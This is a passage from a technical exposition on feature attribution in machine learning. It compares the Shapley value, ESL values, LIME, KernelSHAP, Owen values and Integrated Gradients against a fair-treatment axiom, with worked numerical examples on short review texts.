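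The proof compares a feature i in T with a feature j outside it. Adding j to a coalition without i leaves T incomplete, so the score is 0. Adding i instead gives a score of 0 or 1. Feature i is therefore at least as relevant as j, so under fair treatment i receives at least as much credit. Adding features never lowers u_T, so by monotonicity all credits are at least zero.

If a rule is efficient and symmetric, social acceptability requires each member of T to get between 1/n and 1/|T| of the credit. Equal division gives the lower limit, and the Shapley value gives the upper one. In a three-word review, each of the two words in a joint piece gets between a third and a half of that piece, and the remaining word gets at most a third.

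The converse of Driessen and Radzik's result fails. Casajus (2012), in *Solidarity and fair taxation in TU games*, offers a way to see why. He describes every efficient, symmetric and linear rule as a tax on the Shapley credits of each piece. The rate depends on the size of T, and all n features share the revenue equally. Social acceptability holds exactly when every rate lies between 0 and 100%. Fair treatment and monotonicity also restrict how the rates may change with size:

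- Once a rate reaches 100%, fair treatment keeps it there for all larger pieces. A rule that taxes single-feature pieces at 100% and pairs at 0% is socially acceptable but breaks this condition. Suppose "superb" scores 0.4 alone, "top" and "notch" score 0.4 only together, and no coalition scores more. "Superb" is at least as relevant as "top", but the rule gives it 0 and "top" 0.2.
- Once a rate is 0%, monotonicity keeps it there for all larger pieces. The equal surplus value taxes single-feature pieces at 0% and all larger ones at 100%. It is socially acceptable and satisfies fair treatment, but it can give negative credit where nothing lowers the score, as it did to "film" and "funny".

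Casajus also shows that, for an efficient and additive rule with fair treatment, checking null features is enough to establish monotonicity. When adding features never lowers the score, turning a feature into a null feature cannot raise its credit under such a rule. So if null features never get negative credit, no other feature does either.

The choice of simple games also matters. Driessen and Radzik define a second type of social acceptability on games where the score of T shrinks as more features join. The Shapley value fails it because it gives negative credit to features that lower the score, which is hardly a defect when the game describes a classifier.

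In the table below, "yes" means a rule satisfies the axiom for every value function on which the rule is defined, and "no" means it violates the axiom for at least one. The weighted Shapley values here have unequal positive weights.

| Rule | Efficiency | Fair treatment | Equal treatment | Null-feature axiom | Consistency | Social acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
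| Equal division | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Equal surplus value | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Weighted Shapley values | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| ESENSC | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2v(N)/n minus the Shapley value | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Occlusion | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

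## Linear methods and the test on their weights

The Shapley value, equal division, the equal surplus value and the upside-down rule 2v(N)/n − φᵢ(v) are all ESL values, meaning they are efficient, symmetric and linear in the value function. The first three satisfy fair treatment and the fourth violates it. On n features, n − 1 numbers determine an ESL value completely, and their signs determine whether it satisfies the axiom, so there is no need to search through inputs for a violation.

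### One number for each coalition size

A linear rule builds each credit as a weighted sum of coalition scores. If the rule is also symmetric, the weight of a coalition can depend only on its size and on whether the feature belongs to it. Let pₖ be the weight that a coalition of k features has in the credit of each member, and qₖ its weight in the credit of each feature outside it. Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms*, give the condition that efficiency adds. The credits must sum to v(N), so the score of every smaller coalition has to cancel out of the total. A coalition of k features enters the total k times with weight pₖ and n − k times with weight qₖ, so

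k · pₖ + (n − k) · qₖ = 0 for k = 1, …, n − 1, and pₙ = 1/n

Once pₖ is chosen, qₖ follows, which leaves one free number for each size below n. It is convenient to write pₖ as a multiple bₖ of the weight that the Shapley value uses:

pₖ = bₖ · (k − 1)! (n − k)! / n!

Putting this back into the weighted sum gives the formula of Radzik and Driessen, where s is the size of S:

cᵢ(v) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] · [ bₛ₊₁ · v(S∪{i}) − bₛ · v(S) ], with bₙ = 1

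When S is empty, the last term is zero because v(∅) = 0, so the formula needs no b₀. The formula is equivalent to multiplying each coalition's score by the b for its size and then taking the Shapley value of the result. Since bₙ = 1, the multiplication leaves v(N) unchanged, so the credits still add up to v(N).

The solidarity value, which Nowak and Radzik introduced in 1994, is a good test case. It replaces a feature's marginal contribution to a coalition with the average marginal contribution of all the coalition's members, so weak features share in what strong ones add. Its weights are bₖ = 1/(k + 1) for k < n. In the review "truly moving film", these weights halve the scores of single words and divide those of pairs by three, while the full score stays at 0.8. The Shapley formula then gives "moving" 0.38, "truly" 0.24 and "film" 0.18, compared with 0.55, 0.20 and 0.05 before scaling.

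### The gap between two credits

Fair treatment concerns the difference between two credits, and most of the formula cancels when one credit is subtracted from the other. Write w(S) for the scaled score bₛ · v(S) and aₛ for the Shapley factor s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. Take a coalition S of s features that contains neither i nor j. It contributes two terms to each credit, one for S itself and one for S with the other feature already added:

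- to i: aₛ · [w(S∪{i}) − w(S)] + aₛ₊₁ · [w(S∪{i,j}) − w(S∪{j})]
- to j: aₛ · [w(S∪{j}) − w(S)] + aₛ₊₁ · [w(S∪{i,j}) − w(S∪{i})]

Subtracting the second line from the first removes w(S) and w(S∪{i,j}). What remains is (aₛ + aₛ₊₁) · [w(S∪{i}) − w(S∪{j})], and the two factors add up to s!(n − s − 2)!/(n − 1)!. Both remaining coalitions have s + 1 features, so both scores carry the same weight bₛ₊₁. Summing over S gives the difference identity, which Driessen and Radzik state without the intermediate steps:

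cᵢ(v) − cⱼ(v) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i, j} of [ s! (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · bₛ₊₁ · [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) ]

The differences in the last bracket are the comparisons that define the relevance order. "Moving" and "truly" have two such differences, each multiplied by 1/2. Alone, "moving" scores 0.3 more than "truly", which contributes 0.15 · b₁. Next to "film", it scores 0.4 more, which contributes 0.20 · b₂. Under the Shapley value, b₁ and b₂ are both 1, so the contributions add up to 0.35, the gap between the two words' Shapley values of 0.55 and 0.20.

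The factorials again have a simple meaning. For a given size of S, the factors of all the coalitions of that size add up to 1/(n − 1). Let Dₖ be the average lead of i over j when each completes a coalition of k features. Then

cᵢ(v) − cⱼ(v) = (b₁ · D₁ + b₂ · D₂ + … + bₙ₋₁ · Dₙ₋₁) / (n − 1)

The Shapley gap is the plain average of these leads, and any other ESL value makes some sizes count for more than others.

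### The sign test

If i is at least as relevant as j, every bracket in the identity is zero or positive. An ESL value with no negative b therefore gives i at least as much credit as j.

The proof of the converse uses one value function for each coalition size k. Suppose bₖ is negative. Let T be a coalition of k − 1 features that excludes i and j, and let the score be 1 for T∪{i} and 0 for every other coalition. Feature i is then at least as relevant as j, since it scores higher in one comparison and ties in all the others. But the identity has only one nonzero term, which is negative, so i gets less credit than j. Driessen and Radzik use this function to prove that an ESL value satisfies fair treatment exactly when b₁, …, bₙ₋₁ are all at least zero.

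The strict axiom requires every bₖ to be positive. If they all are, a single strict comparison makes the gap in credit between i and j positive. If some bₖ is zero, the same function gives i and j equal credit, although i is strictly ahead in one comparison.

The test can't be relaxed even for models in which adding a feature never lowers the score. The example above is odd for a classifier because one coalition scores 1 and all larger ones score 0. If every coalition of more than k features also scores 1, adding a feature never lowers the score, but features i and j still differ only in what they add to T, so a negative bₖ still gives i less credit than j.

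The upside-down rule has bₖ = −1 for every k < n, so each gap is the Shapley gap with its sign changed. A rule with only one negative weight is harder to detect by trying examples. With three features, setting b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 1 gives a gap of −0.15 + 0.20 = 0.05 between "moving" and "truly". This rule also ranks "truly" above "film", so it orders the whole review correctly. It fails when the more relevant word leads only in the score it gets by itself.

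This is the rule that put "superb" below "top" in Casajus's scheme, by taxing single-feature pieces at 100% and pairs at 0%. It is still socially acceptable, and the identity explains why. For a piece u_T with t members, the share of the Shapley credits left after tax is a weighted average of bₜ, …, bₙ₋₁. With three features, that share is (b₁ + b₂)/2 for single-feature pieces and b₂ for pairs. An average can stay between 0 and 1 even when one of its terms is negative, so checking only the pieces can miss a violation that is visible in the signs of the b's.

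The sign test sets no upper limit on the b's. Twice the Shapley value minus equal division has bₖ = 2 for every k < n, so it doubles every gap between features' Shapley values. In the review it gives "moving" 0.83, "truly" 0.13 and "film" −0.17. The order is right, but "film" gets negative credit even though it never lowers the score. Driessen and Radzik show that an ESL value passes the sign test and avoids such negative credit, for every value function in which adding features never lowers the score, exactly when all the b's lie between 0 and 1. The upper limit is needed because, if the score is 1 when at least k features other than a null feature are present and 0 otherwise, the null feature gets (1 − bₖ)/n, which is negative when bₖ exceeds 1.

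### What the common rules compare

The table gives the weights of the common ESL values and the credits they assign in the three-word review. C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n − 1.

| Rule | Weights for k < n | Coalition sizes it looks at | moving | truly | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | bₖ = 1 | all sizes equally | 0.550 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Solidarity value | bₖ = 1/(k + 1) | all sizes, small ones more | 0.381 | 0.239 | 0.181 |
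| Consensus value | b₁ = n/2, the others 1/2 | all sizes, single features most | 0.525 | 0.200 | 0.075 |
| Equal surplus value | b₁ = n − 1, the others 0 | single features only | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Least-squares prenucleolus | bₖ = k · C(n−1, k) / 2ⁿ⁻² | all sizes, middle ones most | 0.550 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Equal division | bₖ = 0 | none | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

Every rule uses the full score to fix the total, so the third column covers only the coalitions that can separate one feature from another. The consensus value averages the Shapley value and the equal surplus value, so its weights are the averages of theirs. The least-squares prenucleolus adds the same amount to every feature's Banzhaf value so that the credits sum to v(N).

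No weight in the table is negative, so all six rules satisfy fair treatment. The Shapley, solidarity and consensus values and the least-squares prenucleolus have only positive weights, so they also satisfy the strict version. Equal division and the equal surplus value fail the strict version when there are three or more features. In "very good film", for example, "very" and "film" might both score zero alone. The equal surplus value, which Condevaux and colleagues recommend for images and texts, would then give them the same credit even if "very" strengthened "good" and "film" had no effect.

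With three features, the least-squares prenucleolus has weights of 1 and 1, the same as the Shapley value. With four features, its weights are 0.75, 1.5 and 0.75. With ten, it puts about 71% of its total weight on coalitions of four to six features, while the Shapley value puts a third there.

Funaki and colleagues describe the building blocks of the family, which go back to Irinel Dragan. There is one ESL value for each size k below n, with bₖ = n − 1 and every other b equal to zero. It gives feature i an equal share of v(N), plus (n − 1)/n times the difference between the average score of k-feature coalitions with i and the average score of those without it. For k = 1 this is the equal surplus value. For k = n − 1 it is occlusion with the remainder shared equally, which gives the three words in the review 0.60, 0.20 and 0. The Shapley value is the unweighted average of all n − 1 building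 blocks. The review has only two, so "moving" gets (0.50 + 0.60)/2 = 0.55.

Every other ESL value is a weighted sum of these blocks and equal division. Block k has coefficient bₖ/(n − 1), and equal division has the coefficient that brings the total to 1. Under fair treatment, no block can have a negative coefficient, but equal division can, as in the rule that doubles every gap.

When a model's score is a sum of fixed amounts, one per word, an ESL value multiplies the difference between any two words' amounts by the average of its b's. This is because each building block returns the amounts themselves, while equal division returns their mean. The average is 1 for the Shapley value, the consensus value, the equal surplus value and the least-squares prenucleolus. For the solidarity value it is 0.42 with three words and 0.21 with ten. The solidarity value therefore gives all the words in a long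 text nearly equal credit, even though it always satisfies the strict axiom.

With two features there is only b₁, and the identity reduces to b₁ · [v({1}) − v({2})]. This case arises in the first stage of the method of Amri-Jouidel and colleagues, where men and women take the place of features and v is a measure such as the acceptance rate. They apply five ESL values and report that all five indicate unequal treatment of the groups. This agreement adds no evidence, because for two groups four of the five rules have b₁ = 1 and are the same rule, and the solidarity value only halves the gap. Their theorem that equal group credits mean equal treatment is stated for any ESL value, but it also needs the condition b₁ ≠ 0. Equal division has b₁ = 0 and gives both groups the same credit however the classifier treats them.

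### Rules that are not efficient

Without efficiency, the weights pₖ and qₖ no longer determine each other, but the same cancellation works. Coalitions with both features or neither have the same weight in both credits. A coalition S∪{i} of k features has weight pₖ in the credit of i and qₖ in that of j, and the reverse holds for S∪{j}. So

cᵢ(v) − cⱼ(v) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i, j} of (pₖ − qₖ) · [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) ], where k = s + 1

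A linear and symmetric rule therefore satisfies fair treatment exactly when pₖ ≥ qₖ for every k from 1 to n − 1. It satisfies the strict version exactly when all these inequalities are strict. This means that a coalition's score must count at least as much towards its members' credit as towards the credit of the other features.

Many of these rules average marginal contributions with weights that depend only on coalition size. Game theorists call them semivalues, and *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) describes them as rules that keep symmetry but need not be efficient. Let wₛ ≥ 0 be the weight of a marginal contribution to a coalition of s features. The score of a k-feature coalition has weight wₖ₋₁ in a member's credit, because it is the score after the member joins, and weight −wₖ in an outsider's credit, because it is the score before the outsider joins.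 The difference pₖ − qₖ is wₖ₋₁ + wₖ, which cannot be negative, so every semivalue satisfies fair treatment. A semivalue also satisfies the strict version unless two neighbouring weights are both zero.

The Banzhaf value gives every marginal contribution the weight 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ and passes the strict test. In the five-word review where any one of "superb", "brilliant" and "wonderful" brings the score to 0.8, each of the three adds 0.8 only when the other two are absent. This happens in a quarter of the coalitions, so each gets 0.20. "Funny" gets 0.04 and "film" gets 0. The order is the same as under the Shapley value, but the credits add up to 0.64 instead of 0.84. The least-squares prenucleolus makes up the missing 0.20 by adding 0.04 to each word's credit, which leaves every gap unchanged. Multiplying all the credits by a common factor would also restore the total, but it preserves the order only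 if the factor is positive.

Occlusion uses a single weight, wₙ₋₁ = 1. It satisfies fair treatment but fails the strict version when there are three or more features. In the same review, masking "superb" changes nothing as long as "brilliant" and "wonderful" remain, so occlusion gives "superb" zero credit, the same as "film". Crediting each feature with its score alone uses only w₀, and it misses differences between features that appear only when other features are present.

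A linear rule's resemblance to the Shapley value is a poor guide to whether it satisfies fair treatment. Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, measures how well mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division can reproduce the difference between a linear rule and the Shapley value. With four features, the result is about 99.6% for the solidarity value, 38% for the equal surplus value and 1% for the Banzhaf value. All three satisfy fair treatment. The upside-down rule, which does not, would get 100% because it is a mixture with a negative share, which Feys allows.

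### LIME and KernelSHAP fitted on all coalitions

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, and KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper, arrive at credits by regression. They mask the input in many ways, record the scores, and fit a simple model that adds up one coefficient for each feature present. The coefficients are the credits. If the fit uses every coalition, it minimises

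Σ over S of π(s) · [ v(S) − c₀ − Σ over k ∈ S of cₖ ]²

where π(s) is the weight of a coalition of s features and c₀ is a constant. LIME leaves c₀ free. KernelSHAP sets it to v(∅) = 0 and requires the coefficients to add up to v(N).

Suppose that i is at least as relevant as j but a proposed fit has cᵢ < cⱼ. Exchange the two coefficients. Predictions for coalitions with both features or neither stay the same, and so does the sum of the coefficients, so KernelSHAP's requirement still holds. The other coalitions come in pairs, S∪{i} and S∪{j}, of equal size and therefore equal weight. Multiplying out the squares shows that the exchange lowers the squared error of each pair by

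2 · (cⱼ − cᵢ) · [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) ]

before weighting. Both factors are at least zero, so the exchange never makes the fit worse. With every coalition in the fit and positive weights, only one set of coefficients is best, and a wrongly ordered set cannot be it, because its exchanged version would fit at least as well.

One possible set of coefficients for the review is 0.55 for "truly", 0.20 for "moving" and 0.05 for "film", with c₀ = 0. The squared errors for "truly" and "moving", each taken alone, add up to 0.2425. Exchanging their coefficients reduces the total to 0.0325. When each word is paired with "film", the exchange reduces the total from 0.3125 to 0.0325. The reductions of 0.21 and 0.28 match the values given by the expression.

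The fit also has an exact gap. At the minimum, the weighted errors of the coalitions with i must add up to the same number as those of the coalitions with j. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

cᵢ − cⱼ = Σ over S of π(s + 1) · [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) ] / Σ over S of π(s + 1)

with both sums over the coalitions S without i and j. The gap is a weighted average of the comparisons in the relevance order, so it satisfies the strict axiom whenever the weights for sizes 1 to n − 1 are positive. Neither the constant nor KernelSHAP's requirement on the total appears in it. LIME and KernelSHAP would rank features identically if they used the same weights, and their credits would differ by the same amount for every feature.

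Liu and colleagues give the explicit solution for the version with a fixed total, which turns a choice of weights into an ESL value. If the weights are scaled so that the denominator above is 1, comparison with the difference identity gives bₖ = (n − 1) · C(n−2, k−1) · π(k). KernelSHAP's weights make every bₖ equal to 1, which is why a fit on all coalitions returns the Shapley value. Liu and colleagues test three other choices, all of which pass the strict test. With four features, their b's are:

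| Weight of a coalition | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same for every size (least-squares prenucleolus) | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| proportional to its size | 0.38 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| doubling with each added feature | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The exchange argument requires each coalition's weight to depend only on its size. LIME gives more weight to masked inputs that are closer to the original. If closeness depends only on how many features remain, the argument applies. If it depends on how many pixels change, masking a large region lowers the weight more than masking a small one, so S∪{i} and S∪{j} may get different weights and the argument fails. In practice, both methods also fit only a sample of coalitions, which may include S∪{i} but not S∪{j}.

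Regressions often add a penalty to keep the coefficients small or few. The argument still works if swapping two coefficients leaves the penalty unchanged and the best fit remains unique. A ridge penalty, which is a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients, meets both conditions. It adds a positive constant to the denominator in the formula for the gap, so gaps shrink but never reach zero or change sign, and the strict axiom still holds.

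A lasso penalty, a multiple of the sum of absolute values, preserves only the weak axiom, because it can set several coefficients to zero. Suppose all eight coalitions of the review have equal weight and the constant is free. Without a penalty, the coefficients are the Banzhaf values, which are again 0.55 for "moving", 0.20 for "truly" and 0.05 for "film". A lasso that shrinks each coefficient by up to 0.25 leaves 0.30 for "moving" and zero for the other two, although "truly" is more relevant than "film".

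LIME can limit the number of nonzero coefficients to keep explanations short. An exchange does not affect this limit either, but the best fit may no longer be unique. If "top" and "notch" are interchangeable and the limit is one word, either word alone fits equally well. The method must then credit only one of them, which violates equal treatment and therefore fair treatment. With the exact best fit, only tied features can be treated unfairly. LIME usually avoids the full search by selecting features with a lasso and then refitting, and the exchange argument does not cover that shortcut.

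Penalties that single out particular features can reverse the order, such as one that pulls neighbouring image regions towards similar credits to make a heat map smoother. In a simple case, three regions add 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2 to every coalition, and the first and third are neighbours. The fit again gives all eight coalitions equal weight and leaves the constant free, but it adds the squared difference between the neighbours' coefficients as a penalty. The best fit moves the neighbours from 1.0 and 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.4, while the second region stays at 0.3. The third region is the least relevant, but it now gets more credit than the second only because it lies beside the most relevant one.

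## Methods that can give the more relevant feature less credit

The sign test covers only ESL values. Asymmetric Shapley values and Owen values are not symmetric, because a feature's credit depends on its place in a causal order or in a set of groups. Integrated Gradients uses the model's behaviour on inputs that no coalition produces. The Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel indices count sets of features instead of adding up scores. All of these methods can give the more relevant feature less credit, and researchers who use them usually have a reason for accepting that.

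### Shapley values that favour some orders

Like the Shapley value, an asymmetric Shapley value averages marginal contributions over orders of arrival, but the user chooses how probable each order is. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) brought these rules into machine learning from game theory, where the usual name is "random-order values". They wanted attributions to reflect causal knowledge, such as that age affects education but not the reverse.

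Suppose that two features score 1 together, and that feature 1 adds a further 0.1 whenever it is present:

v({1}) = 0.1, v({2}) = 0, v({1,2}) = 1.1

Feature 1 is more relevant than feature 2, and the Shapley value gives them credits of 0.6 and 0.5, respectively. If feature 1 must come first in every ordering, it gets only 0.1, which is what it scores alone, and feature 2 gets the remaining 1.

A milder preference can have the same effect. If feature 1 comes first with probability p, its credit is 1.1 − p and feature 2's is p, so feature 2 overtakes it once p exceeds 0.55. For two features, a weighted Shapley value sets p to feature 2's share of the total weight, so a weight of 4 for feature 1 and 5 for feature 2 is enough. The usual argument for weights is that players can differ in ways the value function does not record, such as effort or the number of people they represent, but pixels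 and words have no obvious counterpart to these differences.

Every asymmetric value that differs from the Shapley value violates fair treatment in at least one case. Such a value satisfies efficiency, linearity and the null-feature axiom, so it must violate equal treatment and therefore fair treatment.

Frye and colleagues also describe asymmetric values as the only rules that satisfy the three remaining axioms. This requires a further condition, that no feature gets negative credit when adding features never lowers the score. Without it, a rule could double the credits from the order with feature 1 first and subtract the credits from the reverse order, which gives −0.9 and 2 in the example. This rule satisfies all three axioms but is not an average over orders.

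The case against equal treatment concerns redundant features. Suppose that feature 1 causes feature 2 and that each determines the other exactly. Either one then gives the model as much information as both, so v({1}) = v({2}) = v({1,2}) = 1, and the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Frye and colleagues argue that a user who knows the causal direction might want to give all the credit to feature 1. Adding feature 1 before feature 2 does this.

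The same choice has the opposite effect when features work jointly. The feature that comes first gets credit for everything the two features duplicate, but none for what they contribute only together. The argument from redundancy therefore does not justify the credits of 0.1 and 1. Frye and colleagues' interpretation of the numbers can justify them. They interpret a cause's credit as its effect while its consequences are still unknown, and a consequence's credit as what it adds afterwards. On that reading, 0.1 is correct, but the credits no longer show which feature matters more.

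The main experiment by Frye and colleagues used census records and a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They allowed only orders that put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which is one in 495 of all orders. The value function was the model's expected output given the known features, so a person's sex also carried information about their likely occupation and working hours. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Frye and colleagues attribute the difference to the other features that sex helps to predict, including marital status and hours worked.

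They also report that moving the four causes to the front raised their credits or left them unchanged. The same move can also lower a feature's credit, as in the example above, where feature 1 drops from 0.6 to 0.1. The high credit for sex would violate fair treatment only if some feature with less credit were at least as relevant as sex in every coalition.

Restricting the orders can also save computation. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) consider data in which one feature influences all the others, and the others are independent once its value is known. Exact Shapley values are intractable to compute for such data, even for some trivial models. Asymmetric values are tractable for models such as decision trees if the causal order follows the structure of the data. The common cause then always comes first, so the remaining features are independent at every later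 step.

The software package *shapr* (2025) calculates asymmetric values in R and Python from a full or partial causal order that the user supplies. It also offers the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, which require the user to specify which features may share an unobserved cause as well. Because causal Shapley values put the causal knowledge into the value function, they can keep the uniform average over orders, which preserves fair treatment with respect to the new scores.

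### Owen values and groups of features

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, divides the credit among groups of features and then within each group. It is another random-order value, which gives equal probability to every order in which the members of each group arrive consecutively and zero probability to all other orders.

Take three features that score 1 only when all of them are present, and let feature 1 again add 0.1 to every coalition. If the groups are {1,2} and {3}, four orders remain: 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. The last feature to arrive completes the set and gets the 1. Feature 3 is last in two of the four orders, so its credit is 0.5. Feature 1 is last in only one, so it gets 0.25 plus its own 0.1, or 0.35. Feature 1 is more relevant than feature 3, but it gets less credit because it shares a group with feature 2.

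| Groups | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (Shapley value) | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| {1,2} and {3} | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| {1,3} and {2} | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| {2,3} and {1} | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Owen value gives the more relevant of two features at least as much credit when both are in the same group. Swapping the two in an order of arrival keeps their group together, so the pairing argument for the Shapley value still works. When groups contain smaller groups, this guarantee holds only for features in the same smallest group. In a text, where the natural groups are phrases, a word that stands alone could get more credit than a more relevant word inside a phrase.

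*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the partition explainer in the SHAP library uses Owen values for images. The explainer halves the image along its longer side, then halves each part the same way, down to single pixels if the budget allows. To credit a pixel, it works down the tree of cuts. At each cut, it considers both keeping and masking the half without the pixel, and gives each option a weight of one half. A pixel d cuts deep therefore gets the average of 2ᵈ marginal contributions. In the example, feature 1 is two cuts deep, and its four contributions are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1, which again average 0.35.

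The main reason for using Owen values is that they take fewer model evaluations than exact Shapley values. A balanced tree with d levels of cuts has 2ᵈ pixels, and Rashid and colleagues put the number of evaluations on the order of 4ᵈ. For 1,024 pixels, that is about a million evaluations, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for the exact Shapley value.

Even a million evaluations are too many for most uses, so the explainer stops after a fixed number. Until then, it keeps splitting the region with the largest total credit. When it stops, the pixels in each undivided region share its credit equally. This can violate the axiom even when features do not interact. Suppose three pixels add 0.6, 0 and 0.5 to every coalition, and the first two are still in one region at the end. Each of them gets 0.3, so the most relevant pixel receives less than the third pixel's 0.5.

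Rashid and colleagues propose a better choice of regions. Their method starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest combined measure of colour range, area and perimeter. They expect pixels of similar colour in a coherent shape to have similar Shapley values, so sharing credit equally among them would do less harm. They report that, for the same budget, their regions locate objects better than the rectangular grid does, and that the 20 participants in a user study preferred the resulting heat maps. They measure whether the highlighted area matches the object and raises the model's score, so reversing the credit of two pixels would barely affect the results.

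They treat the Owen value as an approximation and call the results Shapley values for short. But a larger budget brings the credits closer to the Owen value of the chosen tree, not to the Shapley value. In the three-feature example, no cuts remain in the tree, yet feature 3 still gets 0.50 instead of 0.33.

### Integrated Gradients and symmetric monotonicity

A coalition either keeps a feature or masks it completely. Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead moves all features together from a baseline to the input, for example from a black image to the full picture through gradually brighter copies. Write b for the baseline, x for the input and f for the model's score. The credit of feature i is

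IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

The integral is the average slope of the score in feature i along the straight line from b to x. The method multiplies this average by the change in the feature.

Averaging the slope makes the credits add up to the total change. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give the example of a firm whose spending is the product of the amount it buys, the unit price and the exchange rate. The three factors rise from 4, 1 and 1 to 5, 12 and 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each factor's change by the slope at the end point gives credits of 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. With average slopes, the credits are about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

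The Shapley value gives the same three numbers if masking a factor means returning it to its old value. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients agree whenever the function is the sum of a multilinear part, in which no variable multiplies itself, and an additive part, in which each variable has its own separate term. Integrated Gradients therefore satisfies fair treatment for such functions, but neural networks rarely have this form.

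The function f = x₁ + 6·x₁(1 − x₁)·x₂ shows how far the methods can diverge. Let the baseline be (0,0) and the input (1,1). The masking game has these scores:

v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0, v({1,2}) = 1

Feature 2 affects the score only when x₁ is strictly between 0 and 1. No coalition produces such an input, so feature 2 is a null feature and the Shapley value gives all the credit to feature 1. On the straight line, both variables equal t. The slope in x₁ is 1 + 6t(1 − 2t), which averages 0, and the slope in x₂ is 6t(1 − t), which averages 1. Integrated Gradients therefore gives all the credit to feature 2.

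Integrated Gradients does obey a continuous counterpart of fair treatment called symmetric monotonicity. Let F and G be two models with the same baseline and input, and let features i and j both differ from their baselines. Writing Aᵢ(F) for the credit of feature i under F, the axiom requires:

if ∂F/∂xᵢ ≤ ∂G/∂xⱼ at every point between baseline and input, then Aᵢ(F)/(xᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ Aⱼ(G)/(xⱼ − bⱼ)

A feature that equals its baseline must get zero credit. When i = j, the axiom is a continuous form of consistency. When F = G, it compares two features under one model, as fair treatment does, but it compares their credit per unit of change. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because its credit per unit of change is the average slope, and slopes that are smaller everywhere cannot have a larger average.

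Having the larger slope everywhere is a stronger condition than being more relevant. Suppose two features, i and j, rise by the same amount from baseline to input, and the score's slope in i is always at least its slope in j. If we start with j at its input value and i at its baseline, then lower j and raise i at the same rate, the score never falls. So v(S∪{i}) ≥ v(S∪{j}) for every S, and i is at least as relevant as j. The converse fails in the example. The slope in x₁ is 1 at the baseline and −5 at the input, while the slope in x₂ is 0 at both, so neither feature has the larger slope everywhere.

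*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) proves that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies symmetric monotonicity together with efficiency, linearity and a null-feature axiom for features that never affect the model's output. The 2017 paper that introduced the method had made an earlier uniqueness claim, but counterexamples were found. The new theorem applies to analytic functions, which can be written as a power series near every point.

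Many networks are not smooth because their ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, create kinks. For these networks, the proof needs either a version of the axiom that uses small steps instead of slopes, or an extra condition that rules out negative credit when no feature lowers the score by moving towards the input. Integrated Gradients is undefined when its straight-line path runs along a kink, as it does for the function max(x₁, x₂) between (0,0) and (1,1).

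These axioms conflict with fair treatment in the masking game, as two functions show:

F = 3x₁² − 2x₁³ and G = 6·x₁(1 − x₁)·x₂

The slope of F in x₁ and the slope of G in x₂ are both 6x₁(1 − x₁), so symmetric monotonicity gives feature 1 under F the same credit as feature 2 under G. F depends only on x₁ and rises from 0 to 1, so both credits are 1. G is 0 at both ends, so by efficiency its credits sum to 0 and feature 1 gets −1 under G. The function in the worked example is x₁ + G, so by linearity feature 1 gets 1 − 1 = 0 and feature 2 gets 1. Any method that satisfies the four axioms must therefore give feature 1 less credit than feature 2 in this example, even though feature 1 is more relevant.

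Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the result with the function x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (2,2). The function is zero when either feature is set to its baseline, so the two features are interchangeable in the masking game and the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Integrated Gradients splits it 100 to 1, in proportion to the exponents. They consider the equal split naive and the 100-to-1 split equitable.

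This argument is more convincing for quantities such as temperature or brightness, which can take the values between baseline and input, than for words. A text either contains a word or does not, and the word's numerical code at half strength does not correspond to any text. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single method is best for every purpose.

Another reason to prefer Integrated Gradients is that it takes less computation, because it follows one path while the Shapley value averages over n! paths. Sarpong and Commey mention variants that also follow a single path, but adapt it to the model or pass through blurred versions of an image. By the uniqueness theorem, a variant whose credits differ from those of Integrated Gradients on analytic functions must violate at least one of the four axioms.

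### Indices that count minimal sufficient sets

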